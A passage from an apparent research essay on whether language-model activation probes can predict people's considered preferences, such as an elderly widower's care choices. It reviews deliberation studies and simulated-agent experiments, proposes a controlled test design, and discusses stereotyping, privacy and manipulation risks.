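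Opinions didn't reliably converge either. In the 2022 event, the variance in answers to the typical question fell by only 4%, and disagreement grew on more than a third of the questions. In 2023, the typical fall was 9%. Both events measured opinions about public policy after a few sessions, so they show little about where Ruth and Joseph would end up after months of thought about their own lives. Still, they give no reason to expect informed people to want the same thing.

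The outcome of a discussion also seems to depend on who else takes part. In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues rated how supportive each group's statements were on a scale from 0 to 2. Groups one point higher on that scale moved 1.6 points further towards supporting the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale. Participants who hadn't spoken on the topic moved by 1.2 points. The association was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples, as we'd expect if people were responding to reasons, but the study can't show what caused the changes. If Joseph's considered view depends on which seven strangers he meets, one discussion isn't enough to establish it.

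Simulated discussions are no substitute for real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes 498 agents built from the survey records of a real South Korean panel, which debated in 2017 whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they received information, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. With six different models playing the agents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, and every simulation ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. The results were similar when the agents couldn't see one another's arguments.

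The agents had only five facts about each person, including age and party, so more detailed profiles might do better. The panel's total could also have stayed steady because many individual changes cancelled out. But a simulation that gets the total wrong can't be trusted to show which individuals would change their minds.

### A decisive test

A convincing test would involve people who face a real decision, such as older people choosing whether to stay at home, move into care or move to a sheltered flat. Researchers would record facts about each person and their first choice. They would then randomly assign half the participants to receive balanced information, visits and discussion, and ask everyone to choose again several weeks later. They would train the probe on data from some participants and test it on the others.

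The test should include pairs of people who match on age, sex, income, health and marital status but disagree after reflection. Suppose Joseph ends up preferring care and a similar widower prefers home. A probe that uses only demographics gives the two men the same score, so it can only guess which of them chose care. With 400 such pairs, a probe that guesses would be right about 45% to 55% of the time in 19 out of 20 studies, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence that the probe uses information about the person beyond these demographics.

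The probe should also beat several simpler methods that receive the same information:

- a strong text encoder, like the one that Gilg and colleagues used as a baseline, with a readout trained on the same choices
- the language model's own answer when the description is in its prompt
- the same probe with another person's facts
- a pooled axis

If the text encoder does as well as the probe, the personal information is in the text, and reading the model's activations adds nothing. The descriptions of the options should be equally accurate, because the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found also separated true statements from false ones.

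Above all, the probe should predict people's revised answers better than it predicts their original ones. Suppose 200 test participants receive the information and 60 change their minds. A probe that perfectly reproduced their first choices would be right about 140 of the revised answers, or 70%, without capturing any effect of reflection, because it would be wrong about all 60 people who changed.

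Some answers change for no good reason, so the control group matters here as well. The relevant quantity is

(A₂ − A₁) for the informed group − (A₂ − A₁) for the control group

where A₁ is the probe's accuracy on first answers and A₂ its accuracy on second answers. If accuracy rises from 62% to 68% in the informed group and from 62% to 63% in the control group, the result is five percentage points.

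A probe could still get a positive result by learning that information makes most people favour night-time carers. To check for this, researchers should repeat the calculation with another person's facts. If the five points remain, the probe has learned how people in general respond to information, but if they mostly disappear, it has learned something about how this person responds. The strongest test would use matched people whose preferences changed in opposite directions after they received the same information.

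To be useful, the probe would also have to predict the person's revised answer better than their first answer does, which in this example means beating 70%. Otherwise, it would be better to ask Joseph what he wants and use his answer.

### Stereotyping, privacy and manipulation

A probe could treat Joseph as a typical widower while appearing to give him a direction of his own. Jang and colleagues found that two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices on survey questions 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people. The best response is to build z(p) from what people say about themselves, which can be quick. Xu and colleagues' system chose which questions to ask, and after about eight of 131 questions it had 93.5% of the benefit of a person's full survey history. On another survey, though, it stopped after a quarter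 of the questions with only 62.5% of the benefit. This approach is also weakest for people with severe dementia, who can't answer questions and for whom a prediction would be most useful.

The numbers that make the probe personal are also a profile of the person, which raises a privacy concern. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) names profiling as a risk of storing such numbers, which can reveal more than a person meant to disclose. The main direction in VISTA had a correlation of 0.49 with people's scores for loyalty, authority and purity on a moral questionnaire that the system had never seen. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) notes that a network that computes personal parameters can run on the user's own device, so the data never has to leave it. That protects Joseph from the company that made the software, but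 not from a relative or carer who can open his tablet, so he should also be able to delete the profile.

The most serious danger is manipulation. A care-home company with access to Joseph's direction could work out which facts to show him and which to leave out, then tell him that he would choose its home "on reflection". It could dismiss any objection as a sign that he hadn't reflected enough. As a minimal safeguard, Shemmer proposes that someone the person has good reason to trust should be able, in principle, to see why an informed adviser's advice makes sense. By that standard, a high probe score is never enough by itself. The probe's operator would have to give Joseph the facts behind the recommendation, in a form that an independent adviser could check, and leave the decision to him. If the probe were right, the facts would often persuade him, so his refusal would be evidence that it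 was wrong.
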